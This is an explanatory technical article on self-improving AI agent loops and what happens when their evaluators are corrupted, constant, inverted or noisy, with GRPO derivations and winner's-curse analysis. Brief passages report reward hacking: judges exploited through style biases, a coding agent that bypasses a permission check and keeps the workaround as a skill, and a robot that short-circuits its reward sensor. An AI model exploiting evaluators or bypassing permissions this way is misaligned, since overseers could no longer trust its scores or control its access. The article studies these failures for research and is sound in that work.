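# Self-improving agent loops when the reward signal is corrupted or removed

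## What a self-improving loop is, and how its evaluator can fail

A self-improving loop is a procedure that repeatedly changes a system, judges the changes, and builds on the ones it keeps. In current AI research the system is usually an agent built on a large language model, and the loop either trains the model further or rewrites the software around it. The part of the loop that judges changes is called the evaluator. It may be a suite of unit tests, a benchmark, a program that checks answers, or a second language model, and the scores it returns are the reward signal. When those scores are wrong or missing, some loops only improve the system more slowly, while others make it worse.

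In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good speculated about machines that design more capable successors. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected reward. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical system, so working loops instead measure whether a change improves performance, and those measurements can be wrong. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example, the 1980s program EURISKO, which modified its own problem-solving rules. Its practical success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted its outputs and removed unproductive rules by hand.

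### The parts of a loop

A self-improving loop has four parts. A proposer produces candidate changes, an evaluator scores them, an acceptance rule determines which to keep, and a memory carries the kept material into the next round. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, similarly divide a round into generating candidates, selecting among them and committing the selected change. In their formulation, an accepted change may or may not be an improvement.

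The evaluator scores a change, while the acceptance rule determines whether to keep it, and the difference matters when scores become unreliable. The legal-agent framework in *Parthenon Law* (2026) keeps a change only if its audited score beats the best so far. In the production customer-service system described in *CARE* (2026), an outside model diagnoses failures and a person approves each new version before it goes live. A purely numerical rule accepts a change with an inflated score, but a person may still reject it.

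An agent consists of a model, whose behaviour depends on its numerical parameters, and a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. A weight-training loop changes the parameters, usually by reinforcement learning. A design loop edits only the scaffold, and these edits are typically faster to make and easier to reverse than changes to the parameters.

### One round of weight training

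Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common reinforcement-learning method for language models. For a given question the model writes a group of answers, say eight. A checker scores each one, often with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. GRPO then compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. The advantage sets the direction and size of the change to the model's parameters. Answers that score above the group's average become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely (*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, 2025).

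Suppose two of the eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Because the advantages sum to zero, a rare success gets a large positive advantage, and the matching negative total is divided among the many failures.

In this loop, the model is its own proposer and its parameters are the memory. The update formula serves as a graded acceptance rule that never rejects a whole round. Every update goes into the parameters, so undoing one means restoring a saved copy. GRPO has no independent access to the right answer and receives verdicts from the checker; as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) puts it, GRPO "does not decide truth by itself."

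### One round of redesign

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS; Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) describes an early form of the design loop. A "meta agent", a language model instructed to program other agents, reads an archive of earlier designs and their scores. It describes a new design, writes the code, and reviews the design twice for novelty. The new agent then attempts a set of validation questions. If its code throws errors, the meta agent can try to fix it up to five times. The new agent enters the archive with its score, even if the score is low. Scores influence the search because the meta agent reads them before proposing the next design.

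The meta agent in ADAS never changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (DGM; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead has an agent edit its own code and tests that same agent's performance. Each round, the loop picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with higher scores and fewer working children. The parent analyses logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes one new feature, and adds it to its own code to produce a child. The loop tests the child on ten tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code, and on another 140 if it ranks near the top. Any child that compiles and can still edit code joins the archive, and the loop discards the rest. This check is a validity gate, which establishes that a candidate runs but not that it performs well. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%.

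*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (HGM; Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent's own benchmark score correlates only weakly with how well its descendants perform, so a high-scoring agent may still have poor descendants. HGM pools the passes and failures of an agent and all its descendants, and uses the pooled success rate to choose which agent to develop further. It separately chooses which agent to test, one task at a time, so a child that keeps failing does not use up the testing budget.

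*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) calls the pattern that DGM and HGM share "evaluate-and-select": results on tasks influence which agents or lineages are developed further. ADAS fits this pattern loosely, since its scores inform the proposer rather than determine the parent. Some newer loops, including the one in *SelfSearch* (2026), don't use task scores at all. In an evaluate-and-select loop, the evaluator's output can be used at several points in a round, including choosing a parent, allocating further tests and choosing the final agent. In DGM, the proposer also receives this output through the logs, so it would still have some information to use if a fault removed the differences between scores but left the logs intact.

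### How the scores can go wrong

The simplest disturbance is a constant evaluator, which gives every candidate the same score. Under GRPO, if all eight answers score 1, or all score 0.3, each score equals the average and every advantage is exactly zero. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) derives the resulting zero gradient and concludes that learning stalls. Only other terms in the training objective, such as a penalty for straying from the original model, could still change the parameters. A working checker also gives every answer the same score when the model always or never solves a question, and *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that such questions contribute nothing.

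In a design loop, by contrast, the effect of a constant score depends on how the acceptance rule treats ties. If the rule requires strict improvement, the loop would keep the starting agent forever. A rule that accepts ties would replace the current agent with each new candidate, whether better or worse. DGM's choice of parent would depend only on how many children each agent has, favoring those with fewer.

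Removing the evaluator differs from corrupting it because the loop then needs another rule for what to keep. It might accept everything, accept nothing, or fall back on a validity gate. In research on models of human choice, *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) similarly warns that deleting rewards, replacing them with placeholders, and permuting them are not interchangeable. A claim that an agent improved "without reward" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows what replaced the reward.

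A frozen evaluator keeps its criteria while the system it judges changes. The phrase "fixed reward" can mean this, or it can mean a constant score, which provides no information even in the first round. Frozen criteria may provide a great deal of information, and some never become outdated. The answer to a sum, for example, is the same in round 1,000 as in round 1. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), on training models for chemistry, freezes its judge because a shifting reward can destabilise training, and because any improvement must then come from the model.

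When the judge is itself a trained model, the system's outputs look less like the judge's training data as the system improves, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this gap as room for exploitation. Updating the judge alongside the system closes the gap, but the two may then settle on shared shortcuts if nothing outside the loop anchors them. A fixed criterion can also stop distinguishing between candidates, without ever being wrong, because they all come to pass it. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) gives some indication of this. Its loop trains a model until the scores stop separating answers, then revises the scoring rubric. The average stretch of training between revisions fell from 27.0 steps in the first half of the run to 21.4 in the second, which suggests that scores saturated sooner as the model improved.

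Evaluators also make plain mistakes. A mistake is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. Suppose the checker in the eight-answer example wrongly passes one of the six wrong answers. That answer and the two right ones now each get an advantage of about +1.29, and the other five get about −0.77. The right answers still gain, but less than before, and over many questions the mistakes don't favor any particular kind of wrong answer. How much signal remains depends on the rate at which the evaluator accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, a difference known as Youden's index.

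At the extreme, the scores vary but have nothing to do with quality. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) tested this on a million-parameter model whose training data came from a program generator that itself learned from a reward. Shuffling the rewards among the programs in a batch kept the spread of scores but broke their link to the programs, and results were much worse. Shuffled scores are as uninformative as constant ones, but a loop may respond to them differently. GRPO makes no updates when the score is constant, but it keeps updating the model in random directions when scores are shuffled.

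A systematic error depends on some feature of the task or the answer. For example, language-model judges can favour an answer because of its style or where it appears. Such an error becomes exploitable when it works in the candidate's favour and the system can learn to trigger it. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that bypasses a permission check, receives a high task score, and stores the workaround as a reusable skill. Random errors tend to average out over many rounds, but an exploitable error favours the same kind of change in every round.

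An inverted evaluator scores worse candidates above better ones. In the eight-answer example, the signs flip, so each right answer gets −1.73 and each wrong one gets +0.58. The scores contain as much information as before, but the loop uses it to make the system worse. When *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* negated its reward, the resulting model performed worse than one with random initial parameters.

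### Graceful degradation and catastrophic failure

The term graceful degradation comes from fault-tolerant computing, where it describes a machine that keeps running at reduced capacity after some of its parts fail, such as a computer that slows down when it loses one of its processors. In a self-improving loop, the part that fails is the evaluator. The loop degrades gracefully if its gains shrink as the evaluator worsens but the system keeps working. It fails catastrophically if it makes the system perform much worse than it did at the start or stop working altogether.

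A self-improving loop can be judged by its gain and its reliability. Gain is the system's final performance minus its starting performance, measured outside the loop. Reliability is the chance that the loop's current system still works and is no worse than the one it started from. A loop that rejects every candidate has perfect reliability and no gain, so reliability alone is little reason to use a loop. A loop with a large average gain may still ruin one run in ten. *What Broke & Why* (2026) draws a similar distinction between "optimization quality" and "bare survival" in reinforcement-learning runs. One run without auxiliary reward terms collapsed into calling tools repeatedly, and training stopped at around step 600. Another run, which lacked the rule that made the auxiliary rewards depend on a correct answer, survived but did worse and declined.

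Five outcomes cover the range.

| Outcome | Performance on an outside test | Works, and no worse than at the start? |
|---|---|---|
| Slower gain | Reaches the usual level, but later | Yes |
| Lower plateau | Rises, then levels off below the usual level | Yes |
| No gain, function intact | Stays flat | Yes |
| Slow decline | Drifts below the starting point | No |
| Collapse | Falls steeply, or the system no longer runs | No |

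Reliability is the share of runs that end in one of the top three rows. Slow decline is hard to classify under the two definitions, since a small loss after ten rounds may be a catastrophic one after a hundred. The top two rows are hard to tell apart in a short run. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) studied critics, which are models that write critiques of an agent's attempts, and compared a frozen critic with one that trained alongside the agent. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, the frozen critic could look strong early on, but progress then slowed and the version with the co-trained critic overtook it.

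These outcomes cannot be distinguished by the loop's own scores, because a broken evaluator may report progress in all five. Distinguishing them requires, at minimum, an outside test on tasks that played no part in selection. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent for household tasks that edits itself overnight. One night, the agent completed more tasks in its own small tests, but a check on reserved tasks did not confirm the improvement. Sound evaluators need the same check. On the 50 tasks that guided DGM's search on Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, success rose from 14.0% to 38.0%; on the full benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvement was real, but about a third smaller than the loop's own scores implied.

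A loop's reliability is a probability, so estimating it requires running the whole loop repeatedly. Hu and colleagues tested a finished agent five times, which measures the noise in that agent's score but not how much the result would change if the search were run again. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) finds that results vary between runs and with the order of the tasks. Few groups can repeat the loop many times, since a single DGM run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks. But if a loop collapses in one run out of ten, there is about a 59% chance that five runs will include no collapse.

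The share of rounds that yield a working system is the measurement most easily lost, because loops discard broken candidates. Zhang and colleagues plot the average score of agents that can still edit code, and that average could hold steady even if most new candidates failed to run. The best score so far can also hide failures. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, an earlier loop, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, hit repeated errors after using 45% of its budget and made no further changes to itself. On a chart of best scores, a loop that has stopped this way looks the same as one that is still running but has reached a plateau.

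## Theory: learning from verdicts that are sometimes wrong

A model can still learn from a checker that makes random mistakes, provided the checker is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case for a language model trained with GRPO. It concludes that random errors change how fast training goes but not where it ends, unless the checker is more likely to accept wrong answers than right ones, in which case training makes the model worse. Older theory, which allows for less convenient kinds of error, reaches less reassuring conclusions.

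### Youden's index

Let FN, the false-negative rate, be the probability that the checker rejects a right answer, and let FP, the false-positive rate, be the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The checker then accepts right answers at a rate of 1 − FN. In these terms Youden's index, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, is

J = (1 − FN) − FP = 1 − FN − FP

A perfect checker has J = 1, a coin toss has J = 0, and a checker that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones has a negative J. A checker can make many mistakes and still have a positive J. If it rejects 70% of right answers but never accepts a wrong one, J is 0.3.

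*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors, and its figures give an idea of typical values of J. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J was about 0.90. A language-model judge on the same problems rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so J was about 0.50.

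### From verdicts to changes in the model

Take a single question, and let p be the probability that the model answers it wrongly. If the checker gives 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, the average score is

q = (1 − p)(1 − FN) + p·FP = (1 − FN) − J·p

and the standard deviation of the scores is σ = √(q(1 − q)).

Right answers score 1 − FN on average, so their average advantage under GRPO is (1 − FN − q)/σ, which simplifies to J·p/σ. Wrong answers score FP on average, and their average advantage is (FP − q)/σ, or −J(1 − p)/σ. The gap between the two is

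average advantage of right answers − average advantage of wrong answers = J/σ

In the earlier example, six of the eight answers were wrong, so p = 0.75. With a perfect checker, the advantages were +1.73 for right answers and −0.58 for wrong ones, a gap of 2.31. If FN = 0.2 and FP = 0.3, J falls to 0.5, σ rises from 0.43 to 0.49, and the average advantages become +0.76 and −0.25. The gap shrinks to 1.01, less than half what it was, but right answers still get a higher advantage on average.

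The next step is to find how this gap changes p. Rad and colleagues represent the model's tendency to answer wrongly by a number z, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Each sampled answer shifts z by its advantage multiplied by the slope of that answer's log-probability, which is 1 − p for a wrong answer and −p for a right one. Averaged over the answers that the model samples, the shift in z is proportional to

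p(1 − p) × (advantage of wrong answers − advantage of right answers) = −p(1 − p)·J/σ

A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying the two expressions gives the equation of motion, where η is the learning rate and t is training time:

dp/dt = −η (J/σ(p)) p²(1 − p)²

The squared terms make learning slow when the model is almost always right or almost always wrong. With a perfect checker, p falls fastest when the model gets the question right half the time.

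The full analysis allows for many right answers and many wrong ones, which multiplies the speed by a positive factor but doesn't change its sign. The analysis also shows that, even with a perfect checker, the right answer that was most likely at the start of training gradually crowds out the other right answers. The model becomes more accurate but loses alternative ways of solving the problem.

### Why noise changes the speed but not the destination

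Everything in the equation except J is positive, so the sign of J alone determines the direction of training.

- If J is positive, p falls towards zero from any starting point between 0 and 1.
- If J is zero, p does not change on average. Chance still moves the model, because each update relies on a small group of answers, and these fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size.
- If J is negative, p rises until the model is always wrong.

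The error rates affect training only through the factor J/σ. When J is positive, this factor changes the speed of training but never reaches zero, so training does not stop at an intermediate success rate. Training therefore reaches the same final success rate with a perfect checker as with a poor one with J = 0.1. The theory predicts graceful degradation for every positive J and catastrophic failure for every negative J.

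The cost in time can still be large. Late in training, when wrong answers are rare, (1 − p)² is close to 1 and σ approaches a constant, σ₀ = √(FN(1 − FN)). The equation reduces to dp/dt ≈ −(ηJ/σ₀)p², whose solution for large t is

p ≈ σ₀/(ηJt)

With FN = 0.2 and FP = 0.3, σ₀ is 0.4 and J is 0.5, so p ≈ 0.8/(ηt). With both rates at 0.4, σ₀ is about 0.49 and J is 0.2, so p ≈ 2.45/(ηt). The error rate p falls to 5% at ηt = 16 in the first case and at ηt = 49 in the second, which is about three times as long.

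If the checker never rejects a right answer, σ₀ is zero and a different formula applies, p ≈ 4/(η²Jt²). Wrong answers then disappear much faster, because σ shrinks as they become rare and each remaining one gets a very large negative advantage. False negatives remove this effect by keeping the scores spread out even when nearly every answer is right. Training with a perfect checker reaches a 5% error rate at ηt of about 9 and a 0.5% error rate at about 28. With the checker that has FN = 0.2 and FP = 0.3, it reaches them at about 16 and 160. Rad and colleagues suggest that training at J = 0.5 needs roughly twice the computation, but by their own formulas this factor keeps growing as the target error rate falls.

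### The test on Python code

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 problems for training and 594 others for validation. The model wrote eight programs for each problem, and unit tests checked them. The researchers then flipped some of the pass-or-fail verdicts at random, at rates that depended only on whether the program had passed. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 training steps. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

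| J | FP | FN | Solved at first attempt | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of every run agrees with the theory. The model improved whenever J was positive, barely changed at J = 0, and lost almost all of its ability at J = −0.1.

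The claim that noisy training eventually reaches the same score as clean training is harder to confirm. After the same number of steps, the noisy runs scored lower than the clean one. They could have been improving more slowly towards the same score or levelling off at a lower one, and Rad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which from 1,410 steps. The distinction matters little for anyone with a fixed training budget, since noise lowers the final score either way.

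The two runs at J = 0.3 suggest that J alone does not determine the score at a given step. The run with only false negatives reached 16.0%, and the run with only false positives reached 14.6%. The difference is about eight problems out of 594, averaged over five runs, so it is modest evidence, but the equation of motion predicts it. Learning speed depends on J/σ, and σ differs between the two checkers. At the start, the model was wrong 87% of the time on average. At that error rate, the checker with only false negatives accepts about 4% of answers, which gives a σ of about 0.19, while the checker with only false positives accepts about 74%, which gives a σ of about 0.44. Training should therefore start about 2.3 times faster with false negatives. This is a rough estimate because the theory applies to each question separately and some questions are much easier than others.

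Rad and colleagues instead explain the difference with the late-time formulas, but those predict faster progress when there are no false negatives, and the run without false negatives finished lower. The formulas also describe a model that is nearly always right, whereas this one still failed more than 80% of the problems.

The collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than the theory predicts. At any given p, the equation predicts that this run moves in the opposite direction from the clean run, at no more than about a tenth of its speed. Yet this run lost 12.6 points, while the clean run gained 8.0. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model may write longer answers, which exceed the length limit and automatically score zero. Correct answers cut off this way count as extra false negatives, which lower J further. If so, an evaluator that is only slightly worse than chance can do more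 damage than the theory predicts from its measured error rates.

### What the result depends on

The derivation assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted, whatever its style or content. If one kind of wrong answer passes more often than right answers do, GRPO can make it more common even when J, averaged over all answers, is high. The theory therefore does not cover errors that a model can learn to exploit in this way.

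The model must also produce some right answers from the start. If p is exactly 1, the equation gives no change, because there are no right answers to reinforce. A very low success rate causes a similar problem in practice. If the model is right once in a thousand attempts, more than 99% of groups of eight contain no right answer. With a perfect checker, the model learns nothing from those groups. A checker with false positives gives some of the wrong answers higher scores, so the model changes only in response to the checker's mistakes.

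A noisy checker leads to the same final error rate as a perfect one only if training time is unlimited and there is no penalty for moving away from the original model. Many training runs include such a penalty, known as a KL penalty, which Rad and colleagues left out of their experiment but included in their analysis. With the penalty, training settles where the effect of the reward balances the penalty. A noisier checker weakens the reward's effect, so training stops closer to the original model. Suppose the original model is wrong half of the time, and the penalty is strong enough that training with a perfect checker ends at 18% wrong. By their equation, the same penalty with FN = 0.2 and FP = 0.3 ends training at about 29% wrong. When J is negative, the penalty keeps the error rate below 100%, though it still settles above the original model's rate.

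Error rates can also change during training. The equation still gives the direction at each moment, but J may not stay positive. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker, working without reference answers, that rejected 68% of wrong answers at first but only 17% once the model producing them was stronger. Its false-positive rate therefore rose from 0.32 to 0.83. At that level, J is positive only if the checker rejects fewer than 17% of right answers.

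The theory may leave out something important even when J is positive. Gupta and Joshi also report that the model Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in an experiment with flipped rewards on 30% of questions, even though J was 0.4.

### Correcting errors whose rates are known

Youden's index also appears in earlier work on reinforcement learning, as a measure of how much data it takes to undo the errors. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, assumed that errors occur at random with known rates, and replaced each observed reward with a corrected one. For scores of 0 and 1, the corrected values are

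- (1 − FP)/J when the observed score is 1
- −FP/J when the observed score is 0

With FN = 0.2 and FP = 0.3, the corrected rewards are 1.4 and −0.6. A right answer receives 1.4 with probability 0.8 and −0.6 with probability 0.2, which averages to 1. A wrong answer receives 1.4 with probability 0.3 and −0.6 with probability 0.7, which averages to 0. Each corrected reward is noisier than the original, but its average is correct.

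Wang and colleagues proved that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, converges to the best possible behaviour when it uses these corrected rewards. Their upper bound on the data required is 1/J² times the bound for clean rewards, which is 4 times at J = 0.5 and 25 times at J = 0.2. The proof also covers negative J, because dividing by a negative number reverses the inverted preferences, so an evaluator that is reliably wrong is still useful to someone who knows its error rates. The formula is undefined at J = 0, where the evaluator's verdicts carry no information.

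When J is positive and the rates are constant, this correction would not change ordinary GRPO, because it only rescales and shifts the scores, which leaves GRPO's advantages the same. When J is negative, the correction would reverse the sign of every advantage, so the model would learn instead of collapsing.

The error rates are hard to know. Wang and colleagues estimate them by observing the reward for the same action many times and treating the consensus as the truth. This works if the checker's errors are random and independent each time. It fails when a test suite passes the same faulty program on every run, because the consensus is then wrong too.

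Evaluators with more than two grades can also go wrong in a way that J does not describe. Suppose a judge grades answers 2, 1 or 0. It gives good answers a 2 with probability 0.7 and a 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.4. It gives fair answers a 2 half the time and a 1 the other half, for an average of 1.5. More training on these grades then favours fair answers over good ones. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the error model of Wang and colleagues to continuous scores and includes errors that change which behaviour earns the most reward.

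### When errors can be anywhere

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) dropped the assumption that errors are random. Their agent moves between situations, called states, and in some states the observed reward consistently differs from the true one. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. They measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than an agent that knows the true rewards.

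Their first result is that no agent can do well if there are no limits on how rewards can be corrupted. Every world then has a mirror world where the true rewards are reversed but corruption makes the observed rewards identical. Because the agent cannot tell the two apart, it behaves the same way in both, and behavior that earns a high true reward in one earns a low true reward in the other. Any agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. Wang and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that errors follow fixed probabilities.

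Limiting the number of corrupt states does not help much by itself. Everitt and colleagues constructed cases with at most two corrupt states in which an agent that maximises observed reward has a regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, the agent loses 0.99 out of a possible 1 at every step, although 98% of the readings are correct. The low average error rate does not protect the agent because it seeks the highest reading, which may be false. An agent that treats the readings only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly, because it cannot learn which ones are false.

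One of two remedies with guarantees is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. If at most k states give corrupt readings, the agent can learn every true reward provided it can check each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2k different states, which is enough for a majority vote to always be right. The nearest equivalent in a self-improving loop would be several evaluators with separate faults, and three are enough if at most one is faulty.

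The other remedy, quantilisation, is to choose at random among all the states with high observed rewards instead of taking the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, this limits regret to about 0.06 per step. The guarantee would not cover a task with only one good solution, because it requires many states to have a high true reward, so that false readings are a small minority of the high ones.

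### When the total amount of corruption is limited

A third line of theory allows any pattern of errors but limits their total. It concerns bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among K options, called arms, and sees a noisy reward for its choice. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) adds an adversary who can alter the rewards. The total corruption, C, is the sum of the largest alterations from each round.

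Standard bandit algorithms can fail under a small amount of corruption. They test every arm a few times, drop those that look poor, and never return to them. An adversary who alters only the early rewards can get the best arm dropped, and the learner then loses reward in every later round. Lykouris and colleagues run several versions of the elimination process side by side. The slower versions make fewer choices, so they encounter fewer corrupted rewards, and they can overrule the faster ones. The combined algorithm's regret grows in proportion to the amount of corruption, C, which the learner doesn't need to know in advance. They also proved that any algorithm that performs optimally on clean data must have some such growth in regret.

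Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, reduced the regret caused by corruption. Their algorithm never drops an arm for good and keeps trying poor-looking arms occasionally. It works in periods of increasing length and uses only the previous period's rewards to decide how often to try each arm, so an early false reading loses its influence. Corruption adds a term proportional to K × C to the usual regret, whereas in the earlier bound it multiplied the usual regret. In hard cases, where the arms are nearly equal, the algorithm tolerates corruption of the order of √(T/K) over T rounds with almost no extra regret. With ten arms and a million rounds, that is a few hundred corrupted rounds.

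These guarantees are useful when an evaluator fails occasionally, for instance during an outage or a burst of faulty tests, but they offer little when errors occur at a steady rate. If 10% of rewards are wrong throughout, C grows to about a tenth of the number of rounds, and with ten arms the bound is no better than the worst possible loss. The bandit results allow any pattern of errors as long as the total stays small, whereas Rad and colleagues assume random errors and don't limit their number.

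For design loops, the bandit results favour keeping rejected candidates available for retesting, as DGM's archive does, so that an early mistake can be corrected. The comparison is limited because a bandit problem has a fixed set of arms, while a design loop keeps adding candidates, and each new one is another chance for a poor design to receive a high score by luck.

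## Theory: keeping the best candidate when scores are noisy

A design loop usually tests several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, so it may replace the whole agent because of one lucky score. Weight training spreads its updates over thousands of verdicts, so many random errors cancel out. Noise makes a design loop choose worse candidates and overestimate the ones it chooses.

### How much a selection step is worth

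Suppose a loop generates K candidates, scores them all, and replaces the current agent with the top scorer. Each candidate has a true effect, which is the number of points by which it would change performance on an unlimited supply of tasks. Let the true effects follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and let the evaluator add an independent normal error with standard deviation n to each. The winner's expected true effect is

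μ + r·s·m, where r = s/√(s² + n²)

Here m is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, and r is the correlation between measured and true effects.

The measured effects have a standard deviation of √(s² + n²), so the top score exceeds the average score by m√(s² + n²) on average. Only a fraction r² of that advantage is real, because the rest of the variance between candidates' scores is error. The real advantage is therefore r·s·m on average. Animal breeders use the same reasoning, called the breeder's equation, to predict how much selection will improve a herd. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies it to language models that rewrite their own instructions.

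For K = 7, a University of Washington table gives m ≈ 1.35. Suppose s is 3 points and μ is −1, so the average edit does slight harm.

| Evaluator | r | Winner's expected true effect |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1 | +3.1 |
| n = 3 | 0.71 | +1.9 |
| n = 9 | 0.32 | +0.3 |
| n = 20 | 0.15 | −0.4 |
| Constant score, winner picked at random | 0 | −1.0 |

The expected gain per step shrinks smoothly as noise increases and becomes negative once n exceeds about 11.8 points. It can become negative only because μ, the average effect of an edit, is negative. If μ were zero, the expected gain would approach zero but never fall below it.

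A negative μ is realistic. When Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite a one-sentence instruction, the first rewrite often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites did, and later rewrites lowered the score by an average of 0.2 to 13.5 points. At μ = −5, even a winner chosen using noise-free scores would be about a point worse than the current agent on average, so most loops keep the current agent unless the winner beats it. Hu and Tang also found that a few rewrites were disastrous, so the normal distribution is somewhat too optimistic.

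The size of n depends mainly on the number of test tasks. At the noisier end of Hu and Tang's runs, the error that affects the ranking of candidates was about 8 points with 16 tasks and 2 points with 256. In the worked example, reducing the error from 8 points to 2 would raise the value of a step from +0.4 to +2.4.

### Survival depends on the rate of breakage

An edit can also break the agent, for instance by stopping its code from running. If each edit has a one in ten chance of breaking the agent, and the loop accepts one edit per round without checking it, the probability that the agent still works after ten rounds is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

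If a validity gate catches 95% of the breaking edits, and the loop keeps the current agent whenever the gate rejects an edit, a break gets through in only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of rounds. The agent then still works after ten rounds with probability 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.95. The gate needs no task score. A working evaluator also gives similar protection, because a broken agent fails every task and is unlikely to be selected. A loop without a validity gate loses that protection when its evaluator starts giving every agent the same score.

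An agent that still runs after many edits may perform worse than the original. If a loop accepts ten working edits at random from the distribution above, their total effect averages −10 points with a standard deviation of 9.5, and only about 15% of the resulting agents are no worse than the original. With μ = +1, the figure is about 85%. Without scores, the gate can keep the agent running, but whether the agent improves depends on the quality of the proposed edits.

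### The winner's curse

The winner's measured effect overstates its true one, because the top score tends to go to a candidate with a favourable error. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Under the same assumptions, the average overstatement is

m·n²/√(s² + n²)

In the worked example, raising the evaluator's noise from n = 3 to n = 9 increases the winner's apparent gain from 4.7 to 11.8 points but reduces its real gain from 1.9 to 0.3.

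Hu and Tang tested this theory on real loops by scoring agents on 600 tasks not used for selection. With 16 selection tasks, the selection scores overstated the gains from changes accepted in the first round by 9.1 points on average, close to the predicted 9.0. But in individual settings, the prediction was off by up to about 6 points.

In a pre-registered study, the gap persisted over whole runs. The final agent's score on the selection tasks exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 tasks and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On TREC, a question-classification task, the smaller model's held-out gain was 13.7 points with 16 selection tasks and 24.2 with 256, so noise reduced the improvement but did not reverse it. On Banking77, a task of sorting bank customers' queries, the reported gain with 16 selection tasks was 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy ended 0.6 points below its starting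 value, a difference too small to distinguish from no change.

### What re-measuring buys

Testing the winner again on fresh tasks gives an unbiased estimate of its quality. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 selection tasks, scoring the first and latest agents on 64 unused tasks removed the average bias from the reported gain. It also cut the gain's typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many real gains. The extra scoring increased the amount of evaluation by about a tenth.

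Re-measuring only the winner corrects the estimate of its score but can't recover a better candidate that the loop has rejected. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomised experiments, distinguishes overestimating the winner from regret, the loss from choosing the wrong option. Reducing regret requires better measurements before the choice. Averaging nine independent measurements of every candidate cuts n from 9 to 3, which raises the expected step in the worked example from +0.3 to +1.9.

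A loop could instead use the same number of measurements to test more candidates. Suppose it can make 14 measurements per round. With n = 9, testing seven candidates twice yields +0.7, and testing fourteen once yields +0.6. With n = 3, testing seven twice yields +2.3, and testing fourteen once yields +2.6. Repeated testing is therefore more useful when the evaluator is noisy, but it does not help if the evaluator makes the same mistake every time.

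A loop can also correct its estimates without new tests by shrinking each measured gain towards the average, with noisier measurements shrunk more. *SAGE* (2026) does this for a prompt-optimisation loop. The loop's successive measured gains compounded to 29.4%, which the paper calls "optimistically biased."

### Rising curves from noise

A chart of the best score so far can never fall, so it can rise from noise alone even if nothing improves. Suppose every candidate is a copy of an agent with a true success rate of 50%, and each score has a standard error of 3 points. The expected best score is 51.7% after two tests, 54.1% after seven and 55.1% after fourteen. The legal-agent framework's best-so-far rule is vulnerable to the same effect.

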